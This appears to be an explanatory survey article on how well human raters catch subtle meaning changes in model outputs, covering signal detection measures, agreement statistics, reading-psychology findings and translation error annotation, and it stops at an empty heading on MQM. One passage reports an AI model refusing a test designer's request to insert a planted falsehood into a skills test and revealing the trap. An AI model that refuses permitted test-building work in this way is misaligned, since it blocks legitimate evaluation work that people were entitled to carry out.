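# How reliably human raters detect subtle meaning changes in model outputs

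## What counts as a subtle meaning change and how detection is measured

Much of what developers and researchers know about how often language models' outputs are right comes from human raters (also called annotators), people whom a company or research group pays or asks to judge those outputs. Raters mark the errors in a translation, check a summary against its source, or pick the better of two answers. Researchers use these judgements to score systems, and developers also use them to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers record which of two outputs people preferred, train a reward model to predict such preferences, and then train the language model to score well on those predictions. An error that raters overlook can therefore affect a published quality score, a training set, or both.

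A subtle meaning change is a small difference in wording that alters the claims or commitments in a text but leaves its topic and fluency the same, as when "may" becomes "will" or an exception is dropped. Such changes are harder to catch than an obvious error, such as a translation that breaks off mid-sentence, and a reader who checks only the gist will approve them. Any figure for how often raters catch them depends on what counts as a change and what counts as catching it. The second is harder to define, because rating studies commonly report how far raters agree with one another, which does not measure detection.

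### A test for changed meaning

*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) gives a test that two people can apply to the same pair of sentences without first agreeing on a theory of meaning. The meaning has changed if there is a possible situation that fits one version and contradicts the other. In Kaliutau's example, an AI editor replaces "roughly" with "exactly" in a passage about a mineral inclusion that holds "roughly 1.5 percent" water by weight. If the true figure is 1.49 percent, the original sentence is true and the edited one is false.

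Let A be the set of situations in which the original is true and B the set in which the new text is true. The meaning is the same if A = B. The new text is stronger if B is only part of A, because it rules out situations the original allowed, and weaker if A is only part of B. If each set contains situations missing from the other, as when a date changes from March to May, the claim has changed without becoming stronger or weaker. Replacing "roughly" with "exactly" strengthens the claim, since any inclusion with exactly 1.5 percent water also has roughly 1.5 percent. The reverse edit discards measured precision and also counts as a change.

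A rater can apply the test without knowing the real water content, because the test checks whether the edit is faithful to the source, not whether it is true. Even if a laboratory later found 1.500 percent, the edit would still have added a claim that the source did not make. The test also doesn't need a precise cutoff for "roughly". People may argue about whether 1.3 is roughly 1.5, but the test needs only one clear case, such as 1.49.

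Omissions are harder to classify. Taken literally, the test would count every summary as a meaning change, because leaving out a sentence always allows situations that the full text excluded. Raters therefore also need to consider what the task required the output to keep. A dropped exception is still easy to classify, since the remaining sentence makes a stronger claim than the original. Whether a dropped attribution counts depends more on the task. *FACTWASH* (2026), which describes a tool for catching AI rewrites that turn hearsay into fact, contrasts a news summary with a memory record, a note that an AI system stores for its own later use. A news summary can omit "according to the AP" and still do its job, but a memory record that omits those words presents a report as an established fact.

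### The main kinds of change

The table gives one short example of each main kind, with a situation that separates the two versions.

| Kind | Original | New text | A situation that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The scan did not rule out a fracture. | The scan ruled out a fracture. | The bone is broken. |
| Quantity | Some wells are contaminated. | All wells are contaminated. | One well is clean. |
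| Frequency | The valve often sticks. | The valve always sticks. | It opened freely once. |
| Modality | The fever may return. | The fever will return. | The fever stays away. |
| Scope | Only members vote on the budget. | Members vote only on the budget. | Members also vote on the rules. |
| Causation | Coffee drinkers had fewer strokes. | Coffee prevented strokes. | Coffee drinkers exercised more, and that explains the gap. |
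| Names and numbers | The firm paid $2.1 million. | The firm paid $1.2 million. | The firm paid $2.1 million. |
| Omission | Staff may park here, except on Sundays. | Staff may park here. | The car park is closed to staff on Sundays. |

The rows overlap, since losing a "possibly" is both an omission and a change of modality. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from radiology. A radiologist reported that extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone was possibly due to chronic lung disease, among other diagnoses, but a model's paraphrase presented the disease as the definite cause. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase could start treating a condition that the radiologist had only suggested.

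Causal overstatement tends to travel. Kaliutau cites research by Petroc Sumner and colleagues on press coverage of correlational health studies. When the university's press release overstated the causal claim, 81% of news stories did so as well; when the release held back, 18% did. (That comparison is itself correlational.)

Small logical words such as "some", "no" and "most" determine whether a change elsewhere in a sentence strengthens or weakens it. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, explains this through monotonicity, which describes how making part of a sentence more general or more specific affects its truth. If some dogs bark, then some animals bark. If no dogs bark, then no puppies bark, but other animals might. "Most dogs bark" implies neither "most animals bark" nor "most puppies bark". A rater who sees "dogs" changed to "animals"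 therefore can't tell from those two words whether the new sentence claims more or less. That depends on the word in front, which is short and easy to skim over.

### Three rating tasks

What a rater can detect depends first of all on what is on the screen.

Some raters see a single text and judge whether it is clear, fluent or helpful. They have almost no chance of detecting a subtle change unless they know the facts or spot a contradiction within the text, because "exactly 1.5 percent" doesn't look wrong to someone who hasn't seen "roughly" in the original. Belem and colleagues had a related problem measuring certainty. They could have scored each text separately and subtracted, but older automatic scorers gave almost everything a high score and barely distinguished moderately certain wording from highly certain wording. Instead, they showed the original and the rewrite side by side, unlabeled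 and in random order, and asked which expressed the main finding with more certainty.

Other raters compare an output with its source, so in principle they can find every change. Translation raters work this way. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they mark each error's location, type and severity. Under the simpler Error Span Annotation (ESA), they mark locations and severities, then give an overall score. Psychologists would call the comparison a same-different task, because the rater judges whether two stimuli match. *Deciphering human decision rules in motion discrimination*, a study of how people judge directions of movement, points out that participants understand such tasks easily but experimenters find them hard to interpret, because the sensitivity they infer from the answers depends on the decision rule they assume. One participant may interpret each stimulus independently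 and then compare the interpretations, while another may compare the stimuli directly and report a difference once it seems large enough. People checking text could differ in the same way, and they will also differ in whether they take "same" to mean the same gist or the same commitments.

Finally, some raters choose between two outputs, with or without seeing the source. Their choice shows a preference but doesn't identify where the meaning changed. Suppose output A kept a qualifier and output B lost it. A rater who picks A may have noticed the loss, preferred A because it was shorter, or guessed. Picking B doesn't prove that the rater missed the loss, since they may have noticed it and decided that B's better prose outweighed it. To calculate a detection rate from these choices, an experimenter has to build pairs that differ only in the change and account for guessing, which is right half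 the time.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose an experimenter knows which passages changed, because somebody planted the changes on purpose. Two proportions then describe how a rater did:

hit rate H = changed passages flagged ÷ all changed passages

false alarm rate F = unchanged passages flagged ÷ all unchanged passages

A hit rate means very little on its own, because a rater who flags every passage has a perfect one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people's skill at working with AI, points out that scoring only hits rewards suspicion. It proposes mixing true but surprising statements in with the planted errors and penalizing candidates who "correct" the true statements.

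Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for faint lights and sounds, combines the two proportions. It pictures each passage as producing in the rater some strength of impression that something is off. Unchanged passages produce impressions that follow one bell curve, changed passages produce impressions that follow a second curve shifted upwards, and the rater flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. The sensitivity index d′ (read "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

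d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A rater with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.1 has d′ = 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. A rater who cannot tell changed passages from unchanged ones has a d′ of 0, no matter how often they flag passages.

A companion figure, the criterion, locates the threshold:

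c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means the rater is reluctant to flag changes, and the rater above has c = 0.51. If the same rater became more suspicious, the hit rate might rise to 0.84 and the false alarm rate to 0.30. This would look like improvement in a study that reported only hits, but d′ would still be 1.5. In a forced choice between a changed and an unchanged version, the theory predicts that this rater picks the unchanged one with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. That is about 86%, if nothing else about the two versions affects the choice.

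Pegado and Grainger (2020) used these measures on text in *On the noisy spatiotopic encoding of word positions during reading*. They flashed a row of five words for 300 milliseconds, waited a second, flashed a second row in capitals, and asked French readers whether the words and their order were the same. Some rows used scrambled letters instead of real words. When nothing had changed, readers wrongly reported a difference 11.4% of the time for words and 20.7% for scrambled letters. Counting only misses would not have shown this gap. d′, which takes both kinds of error into account, was about twice as high for words.

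Where should the threshold be? That depends on how common changes are and on what mistakes cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard result, which uses a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable an impression would be if the passage had changed than if it had not. The best policy is to flag when this ratio exceeds

β* = [P(unchanged) ÷ P(changed)] × [(value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

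If one passage in ten has changed and all the stakes are equal, β* is 9, a high threshold. The rater with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.1 flags passages at a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. That threshold is right only if the stakes on a changed passage are about four times those on an unchanged one, which seems modest for a drug label but excessive for a restaurant review.

Tests of checking usually contain few planted errors, so rates of exactly 0 or 1 are common, and z is infinite for both. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of changed passages, so five hits out of five become 5.5 ÷ 6, or 0.92. False alarms and unchanged passages are adjusted the same way. The formula for d′ also assumes that both bell curves are equally wide. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* notes that in detection tasks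 the curve for trials with a target is often wider. The same is probably true for text, since changed passages range from a flipped negation to a softened adverb.

### Agreement between raters

Most rating projects have no list of the true changes. What they have is several people's judgements of the same items, and so they report inter-annotator agreement. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, surveys the measures in use. Raw agreement, Pₒ, is the share of items on which two raters gave the same label. It flatters raters when one label dominates: two people who each pass 95% of items at random will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

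κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters had used each label as often as they did but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when raters agree less often than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two raters by computing the share of rater pairs that agree on each item. For example, if two of three raters flag a passage, one of the three pairs agrees. The average share across items replaces Pₒ, and Pₑ is calculated from the overall label frequencies.

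Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. With two raters and yes-or-no labels, alpha is very close to kappa. Its advantages are that it works with missing judgements and can count a small gap between ratings on a scale as less disagreement than a large one.

When raters mark stretches of text, researchers compare the marks with an F1 score. They treat one rater's error spans as the reference and compute the share of the other rater's spans that match it (precision) and the share of reference spans that the other rater found (recall):

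F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A span F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a match. Suppose Rater A marks "exactly" in "exactly 1.5 percent water by weight", while Rater B marks "exactly 1.5 percent" and also "by weight". The version James describes requires identical spans, so this pair scores 0. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, use two looser versions. Span overlap matches any two spans that share at least one character, which gives a precision of ½, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Character overlap compares the seven shared characters with the 7 and 28 that the raters marked, and gives an F1 of 0.40. Human raters of translations in that study reached 0.51 with each other on span overlap.

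### Why agreement is not detection

James repeats Ron Artstein and Massimo Poesio's warning that high agreement confirms that annotators are consistent, but not that they are measuring the right thing. A numerical example shows how much consistency and correctness can differ.

Take 1,000 passages, of which 100 (10%) contain a subtle meaning change. Two raters work independently, each with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. On a changed passage they agree if both catch the change (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) or both miss it (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), which makes 0.52. On an unchanged passage they agree with probability 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. Raw agreement is therefore

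Pₒ = 0.1 × 0.52 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.79

Neither percent agreement nor kappa measures how many changes raters miss. When raters agree on 79% of passages and each flags 15% of all passages, chance alone would produce agreement of Pₑ = 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745, so kappa is (0.79 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.18. The raw agreement looks respectable and the kappa looks poor. These raters' d′ is about 1.5, which means that they do detect a real signal but miss four changes in ten.

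Kappa also depends on how many of the passages have changed, even when the raters' ability stays the same. For the same two raters, kappa rises to 0.27 when half the passages have changed. It falls to 0.03 when 1% have changed, which may be closer to what a good model produces, even though raw agreement rises to 82%. This alone makes it risky to compare kappas across studies with different rates of meaning change.

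Projects often collect several judgements per item and combine them. With three independent raters of the same quality, the rule of combination matters a good deal:

| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Changes caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.60 | 0.10 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| At least two of three flag it | 0.65 | 0.03 | 65 | 25 | 72% |
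| Any of the three flags it | 0.94 | 0.27 | 94 | 244 | 28% |

Majority voting reduces false alarms but does little to reduce misses. If each rater catches fewer than half of the changes, it makes misses more common. For example, at an individual hit rate of 0.4, a majority of three catches only 0.35. This is a problem when people use majority voting to improve data quality, because most raters are likely to miss the subtlest changes. Accepting any rater's flag catches nearly every change in this example, but also produces 244 false alarms that someone must review.

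Real figures can resemble these invented ones. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language-technology researchers judged whether AI rewrites of 282 claims had kept the meaning. They accepted 81.8% of the rewrites, with a kappa of 0.25. If each of them rejected about 18%, that kappa corresponds to raw agreement of about 78%. They agreed that changes were uncommon but not on which claims had changed. An overall acceptance rate like this can help compare rewriting methods, but it is a weak reason to trust any single verdict.

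### Blind spots that raters share

The calculations so far assumed that raters err independently. Suppose instead that both raters flag the same 60 changes and the same 90 harmless passages. Each still has a hit rate of 0.6, a false alarm rate of 0.1 and a d′ of 1.5, but kappa rises from 0.18 to 1 because their mistakes now coincide. Each rater still misses 40 changes, and the ratings contain no disagreements that could reveal them.

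Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a vocabulary for this. They split the error in a label into a part that belongs to the item, a part that belongs to the person and a part that belongs to the occasion:

error = β (item) + ρ (rater) + σ (occasion)

A tired or careless rater adds error that other raters, or the same rater on another day, will often not repeat, so extra judgements average it out. They do not reduce β, the difficulty that a passage poses for every rater. If 30 of the 100 changes are invisible to all raters and each rater catches six in seven of the rest, the individual hit rate is still 0.6. Accepting any flag from three raters then catches 70% of the changes, compared with 94% if the raters were independent, and adding more raters would not raise that figure above 70%.

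When the correct answers are known, shared blind spots are easy to measure by scoring each rater as right or wrong on every item and correlating the scores. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) does this for people and AI models who tried to tell synthetic images from real ones. The four models' correctness correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 with one another, so a second model added little to the first. People's correctness correlated with the models' at only 0.26 to 0.34. For comparison, the independent raters in the worked example would correlate at about 0.07, and the pair with identical flags at 1.

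Measuring detection requires knowing whether the meaning actually changed, which agreement data cannot establish. One solution is to plant errors, but this takes some care. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a skills test whose designers first instructed an AI model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials. The model refused, and some of its replies explained why, which revealed the trap. The designers now use code to insert errors into the model's draft. Unplanned changes in the surrounding text can also distort the results. Kaliutau planted one edit per passage to test AI judges and had a model reword the rest. A review of 24 such rewrites found a possible further shift in meaning in 20. If a rater correctly flagged one of these shifts, a scorer who knew only about the planted edit would record a false alarm.

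A larger worry is that planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that artificial labelling errors can be easy to spot. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) measured a similar gap in automatic checks on AI-written database queries. The checks held back between 70% and 100% of planted errors, depending on the type, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced on its own. Human raters may show a smaller or larger gap than these programs did. Still, a hit rate on planted changes is better read as an optimistic estimate of the rate in ordinary work.

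The alternative is to use a better reference, either a slower expert reading or a second source of candidate errors that someone then verifies. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers had AI models mark errors in texts and checked a sample of the marks by hand. The marks they judged correct overlapped with the human raters' marks by only 24% on a strict count of characters and 51% on a lenient one. Some of that shortfall will come from differences in where spans begin and end. The rest consists of correct marks on text that the human raters had not marked, which comparing those raters with each other would not have revealed.

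### Disagreement that reflects ambiguity

Raters also disagree for good reasons. For example, a milder edit than Kaliutau's might change "roughly 1.5 percent" to "1.5 percent". One rater might flag this because a bare number sounds exact, while another might pass it because scientists round, so 1.5 could mean 1.49. Both have applied the test correctly to a reasonable reading of the new text, so it would be a mistake to count either as careless, or to average their judgments and conclude that the meaning half changed.

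The richest evidence on this comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). This task is closely related to testing for changed meaning, since two texts make the same claims when each follows from the other. Choi recounts a finding by Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski that disagreement on such items persists as more people label them, whereas random noise around one right answer would have averaged out.

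Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to separate legitimate variation in labels from error. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 anonymised pairs of label and explanation, including their own. A label counted as an error if every annotator who had chosen it now rejected all of their own explanations for it. In one item, the premise put the price of newspaper inserts as low as "5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis was that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator had chosen entailment, apparently after misreading cents as dollars, and all four later rejected that explanation. Another had chosen contradiction and later rejected their own reasoning, though two colleagues found it acceptable. Both labels therefore counted as errors, leaving only neutral, which fits because the premise gives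 no upper limit.

Over the whole set, alpha was 0.35 at the start, 0.50 after annotators dropped the labels they no longer stood by, and 0.69 among the labels that colleagues endorsed. Annotation errors and legitimate differences in judgment both contributed to the disagreement. Of the 500 items, 188 contained at least one label that its own annotator later rejected as an error, and many items still had more than one defensible label at the end. The balance differs between tasks. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples in two preference datasets, and that pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

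Choi found that the logical features of a passage do little to predict whether people will disagree about it, even though words such as "no", "every" and "most" make inference harder to track. Across 3,113 items with 100 labels each, negation, quantifiers and monotonicity accounted for only a few percent of the variation in disagreement. The items came from a pool that earlier annotators had already found contentious, so the result may not hold for ordinary text. Chew and colleagues reanalysed the data of Weber-Genzel and colleagues and found that sentence length and word overlap also predicted almost nothing. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label, but the researchers inferred ambiguity from the annotations themselves, which makes the link partly circular. They also defined a wrong label as a departure from the consensus, so a mistake that all four annotators made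 would have counted as correct.

Judgements of certainty seem especially open to interpretation. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two versions of a claim sounded more certain, agreement was low (alpha of about 0.25), in line with earlier work. The low agreement could come from skimming, from different thresholds for what counts as a difference, or from real variation in how sure "suggests" sounds to different readers. Asking raters to explain and later re-judge their labels, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, can partly distinguish these causes. However, this method catches only what raters notice the second time, so someone who misses a lost qualifier twice will endorse their original label.

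## Why readers overlook small changes in wording

To report that a model changed "may" to "will", a rater has to identify the word, work out what the sentence means, remember or look up the source's wording, compare the two, and decide that the difference is worth reporting. A rater can miss the change at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which one failed. Rereading the source helps a rater who forgot its wording, but not one who saw the difference and thought it too small to mention. Psychologists have studied most of these steps separately, usually with volunteers and short sentences, not with people rating model outputs.

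### Good-enough processing

In 2002 Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues proposed that everyday comprehension is only "good enough" for the task at hand, whereas most theories had assumed that readers analyse every sentence fully and accurately. Ferreira and Patson (2007) argue that people build an interpretation suited to what they want to do with it, which in conversation usually means giving a sensible reply. The original evidence included sentences that people misread even though the grammar allows only one meaning. For example, after reading "While Ana dressed the baby played in the crib", people often believe that Ana dressed the baby.

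Few of the works that cite this idea test it directly. *Good enough processing* (Frances, 2024) started from 531 works that cite the 2002 paper and found only 21 that tested its claims directly on healthy adults. Most of the others mention the idea as background or use it to explain a result after the fact.

People seem to read deeply only when the task requires it. Frances counts this among the better supported claims, and it is the one that matters most for rating. Swets and colleagues used sentences like "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated", in which either woman could have done the scratching. People read these faster than versions with one possible meaning, but only when they expected superficial questions. The faster reading suggests that they weren't stopping to choose a meaning. A rater who expects to answer only "is this summary good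 overall?" might likewise never work out what a sentence claims.

Readers also seem to give less scrutiny to words that suit the topic. In another experiment that Frances reviews, researchers recorded brain activity while people read sentences containing a wrong word. When a record shop owner wanted to sell more "letters", the word triggered an early electrical response typical of words that fit their context badly. When a court gave a 10-year sentence to the "victim", the word did not trigger that response, because victims belong in courtroom stories. Subtle meaning changes keep the topic by definition, so they probably don't trigger it either.

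Shallow reading explains other results less well. Qian and colleagues found that people put as much effort into misleading sentences they misinterpreted as into those they got right. Bader and Meng found that German speakers could correctly judge whether a sentence was plausible and still misidentify who had done what to whom. Judging plausibility requires knowing who did what, so Bader and Meng argued that people had understood the sentence and then forgotten the details. The distinction matters for raters because someone who forgets a detail can check the source, but someone who never worked out the meaning has no particular reason to.

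Frances's larger complaint is that the theory is too vague to falsify. If people read carefully in an experiment, its defenders can reply that the task must have required it. Without a rule for predicting which tasks require careful reading, a project manager can't use the theory to work out what instruction would make raters read closely.

### The Moses illusion

When researchers ask "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, but participants still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. The rate fell to 26.5% when people judged statements as true or false. Buttner (2002), who tabulated results from this literature, lists 35.8% for a third experiment.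 Replacing Moses with Nixon eliminated the illusion, presumably because Nixon has nothing to do with the Bible.

Reder and others prefer to explain these misses by partial matching, in which people compare a question with what they know only until enough of it fits. When a question asks how many animals Moses took on the ark, the animals, the ark and a biblical name are enough. Alternatively, people might notice the error and politely answer the intended question. Reder and Kusbit tested this by telling some people to answer literally and others to ignore small inconsistencies. If people were already noticing the errors, ignoring them should have taken an extra step, but it was the easier task. People told to answer literally still fell for about a third of the distorted questions.

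Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, ran four experiments with 914 people. Each person answered 40 trivia questions, half of them distorted, and could always choose an on-screen option for unanswerable questions. On average, people fell for 39% to 53% of the distorted questions across the experiments. Ignorance explains little of this, because in one experiment that tested people's knowledge afterwards, they still fell for 52% of the distorted questions for which they could supply the right name.

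In two of the experiments, some participants also earned money for accuracy. Those in the best-paid group gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. They fell for an average of 7.8 out of 20 distorted questions, compared with 8.9 without incentives, and "don't know" answers accounted for about half of the difference. If "unanswerable" counts as a flag, the pooled figures give a hit rate of 44% without incentives and 46% with the larger ones, and a false alarm rate of 11% in both groups. The sensitivity index d′ is therefore about 1.1 in both groups, which suggests that the money made people more cautious but barely improved their ability to spot the error.

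Readers overlook a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean even when they know it is the Pacific. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, found that experts miss fewer such errors in their own field. Song and Schwarz, in *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, found in two experiments that a hard-to-read font also improved detection. However, readers answered fewer ordinary questions correctly in that font, so I would not recommend it to a rating project.

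The Moses task resembles rating without a source.

### Detecting a changed word

Raters who do have the source are closer to participants in the text change task, who read a short passage, then read it again with one word possibly altered, and report any change. *Depth of processing, underspecification, and text change-blindness*, by Sanford, Sturt and colleagues, presents the task as a counterpart of the change blindness that people show with pictures. Choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped the option they picked, is a related failure that matters for preference labels.

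Readers caught large changes of meaning more often than small ones. In one passage, police have arrested a man with a hat, and "hat" is changed to either "cap", a small change, or "dog", a large one. Readers also caught more changes when an earlier sentence had raised the question of which man it was. This put the hat in focus, the linguists' term for the part of a sentence that answers the question at issue.

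Sturt and colleagues, in *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004), concluded that readers store a word's meaning in more detail when the word is in focus. Suppose a passage mentions in passing that Jamie liked the cider, and a reader remembers only that Jamie liked some drink. If "cider" is changed to "beer" on a second reading, the reader could miss it because beer is also a drink, but would still notice a change to "music".

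In *Enhancement and suppression effects resulting from information structuring in sentences*, Sanford, Price and Sanford (2009) added a neutral version of each sentence for comparison. Their 90 students listened to the passages instead of reading them, first in a man's voice and then in a woman's. A response counted as a hit only if the student said what had changed.

| Position of the changed word | Example | Caught "seat" or another close change | Caught "rock" or another distant change |
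|---|---|---|---|
| In focus | What Simon sat down on was the chair. | 81% | 91% |
| Neutral | Simon sat down on the chair. | 66% | 83% |
| Out of focus | It was Simon who sat down on the chair. | 56% | 74% |

Emphasizing Simon made people worse at noticing a change to "the chair" than they were when the sentence had no emphasis. If emphasis affected only how much detail readers stored, it should also matter more for changes that are close in meaning than for distant ones. The averages leaned that way, but not reliably across passages.

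Qualifiers are rarely the focus of a sentence. In "The fever may return", few readers would take "may" as the main point unless someone had just asked how likely a relapse was. If the results for nouns extend to qualifiers, then qualifiers are usually in the position where readers are least likely to notice a change.

*Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load* (Sanford, Sanford and colleagues, 2005) found that people detected fewer changes when a sentence had harder grammar or made it harder to keep track of who was who. Comprehension did not break down when it was harder to keep track of who was who, so a rater who passes a comprehension check could still miss a changed word.

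Small changes are sometimes easy to see, however. In *Change detection*, people read pairs of sentences in which a noun such as "flower" could become "plant", "rose" or "prince". When both sentences were in the same language, detection was extremely high in every condition. When bilingual readers saw the first sentence in English and the second in French, they caught more changes if the noun was in focus or if its replacement was unrelated. Translation raters are in the same position as these bilingual readers, since they have to compare meanings and can't match the words by sight.

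### The same words in a different order

Some meaning changes keep every word and alter just the order, as when "only" moves in the sentence about members voting on the budget. In the same-different experiment described earlier, Pegado and Grainger compared swapping two neighbouring words with replacing both. People missed 44.4% of the swaps and 23.4% of the replacements, averaged over real words and scrambled letters. The gap was three times as large for real words as for scrambled letters. Pegado and Grainger propose that readers assign words to positions along the line imprecisely, so a word seen in one position also counts to some extent as evidence for that word in the next position.

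Their participants also had to repeat digits aloud while the rows flashed past, which is far from ordinary reading. Huang and Staub therefore used a more natural task in *Using eye tracking to investigate failure to notice word transpositions in reading*, and readers still missed some of the swaps in sentences such as "The white was cat big". One explanation is that readers infer the sentence the writer probably intended and repair the text without realizing it. However, *Readers do not strongly rely on full-context information* found that a word's predictability from its whole context had no reliable effect on whether readers noticed a swap.

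Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, also report that when readers miss an error, their eye movements generally show no sign that they registered it. Readers who don't pause have no cue to reread. These errors make a sentence ungrammatical, which gives readers something to repair. But moving "only" produces another grammatical sentence, so a reader may read every word in its correct position and still not notice that the claim differs from the source.

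### Rare errors and long sessions

Participants in these experiments encountered far more errors than a rater checking a good model would. Half of Speckmann and Unkelbach's questions contained a distortion, 60% of the passages in the listening experiment contained a change, and two-thirds of Pegado and Grainger's pairs differed. The difference matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

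The standard evidence comes from visual search. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. After later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues attributed the increase to a stricter threshold for reporting a target, with no loss of sensitivity. Several attempts to persuade people to adopt a better threshold failed, but brief retraining with frequent targets and full feedback worked.

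A stricter threshold is partly rational when changes are rare. Under the β* rule from signal detection theory, with equal stakes on every outcome, an ideal rater with a d′ of 1.5 would catch 77% of changes if half the passages had changed, 24% if one in ten had, and about 1% if one in a hundred had. The searchers in Wolfe's experiment did not tighten their thresholds nearly that much, but the calculation shows how a rater who reads just as well could miss most of the changes they would have caught if changes were common.

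Rarity can also lead people to over-report a target. In a 2018 study by David Levari and colleagues, when blue dots became rare among purple ones, people began to call some of the purple dots blue. In a 2021 follow-up by Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and others, people who learned after each trial whether they were right tended to miss rare targets, while people without feedback counted more things as targets. Raters seldom learn whether each label was right, so when errors are rare, they might flag harmless rewording. Neither study tested reading, so the prevalence effect may not carry over at full strength.

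Research on long sessions has a similar gap. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They detected noticeably fewer after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Raja Parasuraman showed in 1979 that sensitivity itself declines mainly when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A rater who sets the pace and keeps the source in view avoids both conditions in principle, but fatigue could still make them less willing to look back at the source.

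### What carries over to raters

Readers can miss changes even when they have been told to look for errors, as most of the participants described above had been. Erickson and Mattson warned people about distorted questions, and the listeners in the text change experiment knew that a word might change. Such instructions do affect reading. In *Word Skipping in Chinese Reading*, people who had to report display changes after every trial spent longer on the text than those asked only at the end, although these changes happened on the screen during reading, not between two versions of a passage. But a rater who reads more slowly may still not compare the right words.

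Rereading is a bigger advantage because raters don't have to remember a passage they heard once or a row of words that flashed past. Raters with the source on screen should therefore detect changes at higher rates than laboratory participants when they actually use it. But they are most likely to look back when something already seems odd, and a fluent sentence with one altered qualifier gives them little reason to. Checking every number, qualifier and exception against the source would avoid that problem but take considerable time.

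The laboratory percentages are therefore poor estimates of what raters miss. The direction of the effects is a safer guide. Changes should be harder to catch when the new word is close in meaning to the old one, lies outside the focus of the sentence or appears in a complicated sentence. Even this involves some extrapolation, because the text change experiments mostly altered nouns, and none of the studies above measured how often people notice "may" becoming "will" or an exception disappearing. Readers' eyes skip short, common words more often than long ones, so the rates for nouns may overstate how often readers notice changes to modal verbs. But a radiologist who considers "possibly" the most important word in a sentence could do much better than a student listening for changes to details such as furniture.

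## Marking errors by type and severity in translations

The largest body of evidence on how working raters, rather than laboratory volunteers, check a text against its source comes from translation research. Much of it comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, where companies and research groups submit translations of the same texts and paid raters judge them. These raters now mark individual errors, so researchers can check whether two raters found the same ones in a translation.

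### From overall scores to marked errors

WMT began with overall judgements. In 2006 and 2007 its raters scored translations for adequacy (how much of the source's meaning the translation kept) and for fluency. From 2008 they ranked competing translations, and in 2017 the organisers switched to Direct Assessment, a single score from 0 to 100.

A single score is quick to collect but hard to interpret. If a rater gives 90 to a translation that turned "may" into "will", nobody can tell whether the rater missed the change or thought it trivial. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) add in *Error Span Annotation* that these scores vary so much that organisers need many of them, and that they favour fluency. In WMT's 2023 English-to-German contest, for example, the human translation ranked in the second group of systems by overall score, but clearly first when raters marked errors. About 60% of the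 errors they marked in it concerned fluency and style, which may have counted too heavily in the overall scores. Favouring fluency is a serious flaw in a method for detecting subtle meaning changes, because these changes leave fluency intact.

WMT has used MQM to test automatic quality metrics since 2021, the year Markus Freitag and colleagues published an influential comparison of crowd and professional ratings.

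### How MQM works

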